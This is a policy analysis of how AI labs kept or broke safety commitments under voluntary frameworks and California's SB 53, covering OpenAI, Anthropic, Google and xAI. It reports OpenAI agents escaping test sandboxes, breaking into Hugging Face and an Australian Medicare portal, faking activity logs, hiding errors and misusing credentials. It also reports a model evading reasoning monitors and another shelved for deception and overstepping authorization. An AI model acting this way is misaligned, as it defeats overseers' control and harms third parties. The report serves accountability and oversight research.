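Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. That is about eight of a possible 48 points (three indicators for each of 16 companies), and 11 companies got none. A zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it had published nothing about its security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that companies may have good reasons to keep such details secret. A zero therefore usually means that outsiders can't check a company's security, rather than that the security is poor.

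High scores can overstate what a company does, because the researchers accepted the companies' own descriptions and used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis. OpenAI scored highest, and in 2026 its agents broke into another firm's systems. The break-in doesn't contradict the study, which measured what companies had disclosed by 2024, but it is a good reason not to treat the ranking as a measure of safety.

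AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists three outcomes that the signatories agreed to work towards. They had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns for stricter AI safety, then graded all 16 original signatories. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

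These grades measure how complete and specific each published policy was. A company could earn a good grade and then ignore its policy. The grades are better evidence of whether companies kept the narrower promise to publish a framework, because anyone can check whether a company published one by the deadline.

### Google's late model card and xAI's missed deadline

Google and xAI each made a promise about publishing safety information that outsiders could check by date.

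**Google** committed to the White House in July 2023 to report publicly on the capabilities and safety of its significant new models, meaning those more powerful than GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the other leading models of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well above that level. Google released it to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 and to everyone for free within a week, but published no system card (Google calls these model cards).

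Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, said in early April that the release was experimental, and that Google had already done safety testing and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. Google published the card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and critics said the six-page document lacked detail. The model became generally available in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them and that outside testers had examined the model.

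Google met the literal terms of its White House commitment, because the text set no deadline and Google did publish the card. Its own framework also gave it some support, since it required approval of a safety case before "general availability" but not before an experimental release. But the public could use the model from the first week, and calling the release experimental did not change the risks they faced. Google published the card after people had started using the model, although a safety report is most useful before then.

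**xAI** broke its promise more clearly, because the promise had a date. The Seoul deadline was 10 February 2025. That month, xAI published a draft that applied to future models and said it would release a revised version within three months. By the end of May, it had neither released the revision nor publicly explained the delay. It finished the framework in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline.

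A draft was arguably enough to meet the first deadline, but xAI missed the second, which it had set itself. According to METR, the finished framework still contains no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul signatories had agreed not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* notes that xAI was also criticized for not releasing the results of its safety tests.

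### What California's SB 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law covers "frontier developers", defined as anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

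A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

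The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy each new model. Large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators in the report. Google's three-week delay would now be hard to defend. The law exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, and a company might describe an experimental release that way, but the argument would be weak for a product that people pay to use.

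Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. That is stricter than the treatment of Tesla's Cybercab file, which is entirely confidential.

**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, give each person who reports through it monthly updates, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

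California's AI law limits its whistleblower protections to "covered employees", which it defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Other employees still have California's general protection for reporting violations of law. The definition doesn't mention contractors, though contractors at Cruise were the first to have evidence that a car had dragged a pedestrian.

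**Penalties.** The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as large, and far below the roughly $139 million maximum under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no fine under it.

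Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which was never true of a safety self-assessment. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) therefore understates the law when it criticises it for providing only a "disclosure of intentions". The paper is right that the state sets no minimum. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft also said the bill prescribed no particular standards for the companies' plans. That draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't.

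Requiring a company to follow its own framework also gives it a reason to commit to less. It could be fined for breaking a precise promise to run a certain test before every release, but not for saying only that it takes testing seriously. California will have to decide how detailed a framework must be if the law is to produce testable commitments.

### The first year and the break-ins that did not count

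In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to implement SB 53. It explains the law as a response to a dilemma. AI changes so fast that strict rules might lock in the wrong methods, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and relies on public bodies to check their claims. Singer and colleagues regard it as a first step and want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that administers the law, so they aren't detached observers, though labs wouldn't obviously welcome their main criticisms.

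So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on checking their claims. Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the act gives that office no power to inspect a lab or repeat its tests. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, with the incidents anonymised and combined. Outsiders can test claims by Waymo and Tesla against the individual crash reports that NHTSA publishes, even with parts blacked out, but they won't be able to use California's summaries to test the claims of any named lab.

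The incident rules had their first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The wording of the law largely explains why:

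| What a developer must report | How it applies to the break-in |
|---|---|
| Tampering with, theft of or unauthorised access to model weights that causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage | The known harm was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but with no known death or injury |
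| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The closest match, since the agents faked parts of their activity logs |

Whether the fourth category applies is open to argument. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, which is not obviously a test designed to provoke deception. The state's conclusion probably depended on whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge this, because it decides whether to file a report.

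When an incident meets the definition, the developer has 15 days to report it to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law. An office spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is fair, but the threshold leaves out nearly everything that could serve as a warning. NHTSA requires a report on some driverless crashes that cause little more than $1,000 of damage, and investigators use minor crashes to find patterns before someone dies.

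Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An audit might not have prevented the escape, but it would have given someone outside OpenAI the right to inspect the company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

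### New York, Illinois, the EU and California's next steps

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, but has no whistleblower protections.

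The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on their severity. It also has stricter rules on thresholds than SB 53, which requires a company only to describe its approach to them. Companies that sign the code must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Defining a tier above the current model is useful because the company has to say what would count as more dangerous before it has a finished model that it wants to sell.

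California may soon go further. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Newsom then signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires labs to undergo audits, as *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out.

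On 18 November California published recommendations for strengthening its AI safety rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. If legislators adopted these ideas, labs would no longer write the standards by which the state judges them. The recommendations are still proposals, and Moses expects federal opposition to any binding safety requirement. New California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so without an urgency vote or an emergency order, a bill passed in 2027 would not bind anyone until 2028.

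## OpenAI: the Preparedness Framework and the company's record

OpenAI had two safety frameworks in force when its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. It wrote the older Preparedness Framework voluntarily and uses it to decide which models are safe to develop and release. It published the newer Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Over the next few months, one of its models reached the highest danger level in the Preparedness Framework, agents escaped from their test environments, and OpenAI paused training twice. These events test several promises that OpenAI had already published.

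### How the framework changed before the incidents

According to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI announced in October 2023 that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It published the first version that December. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) called the framework "a living document", meaning that its rules could change.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands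 of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI tightened some rules in this version. It gave self-improvement its own category and introduced two written reports for internal reviewers, one on what a model can do and one on whether its safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI loosened other parts of the framework. It dropped persuasion, gave safety drills a lower priority and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It also said it could weaken its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor, so outsiders could at least see whether it had used the clause.

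The change that mattered most in 2026 concerned autonomy, which had a full category in the first version. In the second, OpenAI kept only self-improvement as a full category and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the research list, because it thought its account of those risks was not yet mature enough. OpenAI made this change more than a year before its agents escaped, so it wasn't meant to excuse them, but it did give less weight to the kind of behaviour that later caused trouble.

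The framework also leaves the final decision with management. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Neither account shows that OpenAI broke a commitment, because the framework assigns its main duties to the advisory group and senior leaders.

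### Astra and the rule to halt development

The framework's strictest rule requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

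On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every run in which it acted as an agent. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported that the company stopped any work on Astra that lacked these controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

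This is the best evidence that the framework influenced what OpenAI did. The company acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical, and the decision slowed an important product. OpenAI had also tightened its controls in June, when its models approached the Critical threshold for biology.

But OpenAI stopped only some of the work, whereas the rule calls for a halt until the company has specified controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore followed the rule at least in part. The framework describes security controls only for High models, so readers can't judge from it whether the new controls met the Critical standard.

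OpenAI had also written in April 2025 that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". On 18 August 2026, after the Astra tests, it announced a rewrite and conceded that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September, and the company released the model soon afterwards with limits on its most powerful cyber tools. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework before the release, and its *Safety* page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

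I consider this commitment broken, although the word "expect" makes it softer than a promise. The order matters because OpenAI had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for a Critical model while it was still rewriting the rules for such models and was under pressure to release a finished product.

OpenAI kept its 2025 commitment to "release information about our Preparedness Framework results" for major launches. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a system card with some unflattering results. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working attacks on them. OpenAI also reported that monitors were substantially less able to detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning.

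### The escapes from testing

OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, and Astra was not among the models that broke in. Constantin counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks.

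Reducing the safeguards was consistent with the framework, which calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. That makes sense for measuring ability, but it means safety during the test depends more on how well the test environment contains the model.

OpenAI had recognised the danger in 2025. It wrote that a model with High cyber ability might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services", and it gave "trying to escape a container" as one sign that a model does not reliably follow instructions. But it required safeguards against a misaligned model only for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI listed limiting a model's internet access in an appendix of possible safeguards, which it said was not a definitive checklist.

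The newer framework was more definite. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described the company's security with two statements that the escapes soon tested:

- "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress means outgoing network connections. The models had to get around isolation controls, so this was probably true as a description of the set-up. It gave readers no idea of how well the set-up would hold.
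- "[E]nvironments are continuously monitored." OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI could argue that the sentence was about network security and not about what models do. On an ordinary reading, the company broke this commitment.

After the break-in, OpenAI introduced a monitor that checks signals inside the model for every token, or piece of text, it processes. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitor adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on all models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the extra computing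 is expensive, this requirement is better evidence of a change in practice than another sentence about monitoring would be.

### When OpenAI told the people affected

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and announced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. The cases involved unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October. Most were from May or June, so the public learned of many of them months later.

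The delay was most serious in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

These dates don't show when OpenAI discovered the breach. It may have known in June and waited at least two months to tell the foreign government whose system was breached, which would raise doubts about its honesty. If it instead found out only in September, its monitoring had missed the intrusion all summer, which would be a worse failure of its safety controls.

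The Frontier Governance Framework, published just before the breach, is little help in judging the delay. OpenAI wrote that it would consider whether the law required a report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". It promised to meet legal deadlines but set none of its own for telling a victim. OpenAI may therefore have followed its framework while leaving the Australian government uninformed. Outsiders can't check this without knowing what OpenAI decided and when.

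OpenAI had been much faster with Astra, publishing its conclusion within a day, perhaps because that announcement concerned a risk the company was managing, while the Medicare case was a failure that had already affected someone else. Still, OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 19 cases. A lab that published none might have had just as many, so the number is a poor basis for ranking OpenAI against its competitors.

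### The Midas Project's allegation

In September the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by not following its own framework (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation concerns the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had published no risk tiers for any of them under its Frontier Governance Framework.

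That framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. After describing its risk assessments, OpenAI writes, "We also publish details of these assessments in system cards", though it may instead publish them in another report issued at launch.

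OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulation. It had written much the same when it announced the newer framework on 28 May.

The wording of the framework gives OpenAI a partial defence. It commits OpenAI to using risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It defines no separate tiers for harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory". For cyber offence, the missing tier label makes little practical difference. Tier 3 is defined almost identically to Critical in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who read that Astra was Critical had the same information.

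The Preparedness Framework has no category equivalent to loss of control, so results under it can't show which tier of that risk a model is in. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk. Astra's system card contained evidence about the model's ability to evade monitoring of its reasoning, which is part of the definition of Tier 2. But readers still had to guess whether OpenAI placed Astra in Tier 2, in Tier 3 or in no tier.

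OpenAI states in the newer document's introduction that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under California law, so it also can't dismiss that document as an explanation with no force of its own. The company could settle much of the argument by pointing to a published assessment of loss of control for each release, but neither of its replies above does that.

The Midas Project, a campaign group, therefore has a strong complaint about the missing loss-of-control assessments and a weaker one about the missing tier labels. Both complaints are allegations. If a court found one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

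### Which precautions came from the framework?

OpenAI took several costly precautions between August and November. Only the first followed clearly from a rule it had written beforehand:

| Precaution | Immediate cause | Basis in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing work on Astra, 7 August | Cybersecurity tests | The rule on Critical models |
| Pausing some reinforcement learning for about two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in and the Astra tests | Partial, because the rule on Critical models covered only Astra |
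| Pausing training and testing of the most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | A duty to review failing safeguards, but not to pause |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Alignment tests | A duty to have safeguards against misalignment, but no pass mark |
| Training without live internet access, announced 18 November | The earlier incidents | An optional example in an appendix |

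In August OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results. The September pause is more impressive in one respect, because OpenAI stopped both training and testing after a model had gained only limited internet access. It also suggests that the August changes had not fully solved the problem.

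The shelved release is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests could stop a product. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model also showed more deception. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks gives a pass mark for these tests, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would apply the same bar to a model it needed more.

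On the day that news came out, while training was still paused, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. It wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says OpenAI was still working on a framework for them. OpenAI was writing its guidelines when a Critical model was already on the market, whereas Aurora had published its framework for driverless trucks almost four years before launching them.

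The requirements became firmer on 18 November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. A central system can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

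These commitments are better than most in the 2025 framework, because a single well-documented incident could show that OpenAI had broken them, but they are too new to have much of a record. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so the figure doesn't include the time a problem might go unnoticed. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI announced these rules in a post, so that requirement won't cover them unless OpenAI also adds them to the framework.

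Improvised precautions reduce risk, and it would be unreasonable to criticise OpenAI for doing more than it had promised. But nobody outside the company could have predicted these precautions from the framework, and OpenAI has no written duty to pause again after a similar failure. It had listed several of the right safeguards in 2025 but made them compulsory only after models had escaped.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

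On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

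The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

OpenAI's 2025 framework says that "any employee can raise concerns about potential violations of this policy" through an internal process. OpenAI would have broken that commitment if it dismissed the researchers for raising such concerns, but the public accounts don't establish that it did. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff share, even with a trusted evaluator, and these researchers may have ignored such restrictions. Or they may have shared only what METR needed. Without the messages and the findings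 of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its commitment.

The dispute matters even if OpenAI's account is right, because outside evaluators depend on employees who will answer awkward questions. The framework provides for such evaluators to test some models but doesn't explain what employees may tell them. After three colleagues have lost their jobs over handling sensitive information, a cautious employee could reasonably decide to tell METR less.

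## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Policy and the company's record

Tomek Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. That same autumn Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR study internal data on unreleased models. Anthropic wrote the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, and has since revised it eight times. The revisions show what the company did with its strictest promises as its models became more capable.

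### How the promise to pause disappeared

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance institute, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The log in which Anthropic (2026) records its revisions shows what else changed:

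| Version | Promise to pause | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Made | Set safeguards for each safety level |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept | Extended the interval between tests from three months to six |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Kept | Split the AI-research threshold in two and added one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Kept | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
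| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped | Introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic says it remains free to pause | Clarified the AI-research threshold |
| 3.2, April 2026 | As in 3.1 | Let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | As in 3.1 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest in early November.

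When Anthropic published version 2.0 of the policy, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Tests in one area weren't designed to establish a safety buffer that the policy required. Anthropic had also replaced some of the policy's autonomy tests without revising the policy itself, though it thought the wording was ambiguous. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

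Few companies publish their own breaches, and outsiders would have struggled to find these. But Anthropic dealt with the late tests and the missing buffer partly by changing the rules. It doubled the testing interval to avoid rushed work, and said in the new policy that it could not yet make confident predictions about the buffer.

Anthropic next dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In March 2025, it promised instead to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In version 3.0, it stopped using safety levels as the policy's main structure and asked developers to make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold.

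The May 2025 change narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic now also excluded sophisticated insiders in general, and any insider whom a state had compromised. It called the revision minor, but employees with access to a model's weights are among the people best placed to steal them. Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard, in the same month that it first deployed models under ASL-3.

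The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter measures only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

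That is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic had competitors and made the promise anyway. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. The company did so openly and explained its reasons, which is better than breaking the promise in secret. But the public lost the only commitment that would have bound Anthropic when safety conflicted most with keeping up with competitors.

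The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the lab to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects labs to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. He accepts that a lab must sometimes relax its rules, but thinks it should need much stronger reasons to do so when an imminent event would otherwise trigger those rules. The May 2025 security change is a good example of why that higher standard is needed.

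### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

There is enough evidence to judge one of Anthropic's safeguards, its classifiers, which are separate filters that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, repeated the "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep risks acceptably low. Later that month, Anthropic first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards, which included these classifiers.

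From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms that outside contractors used to rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic received no records that could have revealed the problem. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) takes these details from the risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026.

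Anthropic later used one of its own models to search every message people had sent during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. A high-risk label doesn't prove that someone was trying to build a weapon, and the model may have missed some high-risk transcripts.

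Anthropic could argue that it kept its promise, because it committed to keeping risk acceptable and still rates this risk as low. It had also planned from the start to relax its filters for some trusted partners, and wrote in October 2024 that it would vet them and that the vetting would compensate for the weaker safeguards. But in this case outside vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic concedes in its risk report that many of these vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated kind of attacker it considers. It also thought someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of them.

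Anthropic therefore broke the commitment on the contractor platforms. It had chosen the classifiers as its protection and didn't know they were off, so for 11 months it had no sound basis for believing the risk there was acceptable. The gap also undermined its first risk report, from February 2026, because Anthropic had rated the danger from known biological weapons without knowing about the problem. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company has since revised that rating for the worse.

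Anthropic kept a narrower promise during the same period. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. A promise to publish a document is easier to keep, and much easier to check, than a promise that a filter is working.

### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

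The policy treats AI that speeds up AI research as a danger in itself, because it could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI had already sped up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

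METR saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training, computing use and staffing, and Anthropic's own forecasts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. METR's evidence therefore came from Anthropic's records and staff.

For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

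| Analysis | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. That wider range better reflects the overall uncertainty, because the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

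METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

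In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure could be consistent with a doubling in the rate of progress, even though it is much larger, as the policy's own example shows. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better methods make each unit three times as effective, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 9. At double the rate of progress, it would grow by a factor of 81. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply a factor of 27 instead of 3, which means they improve three times as fast.

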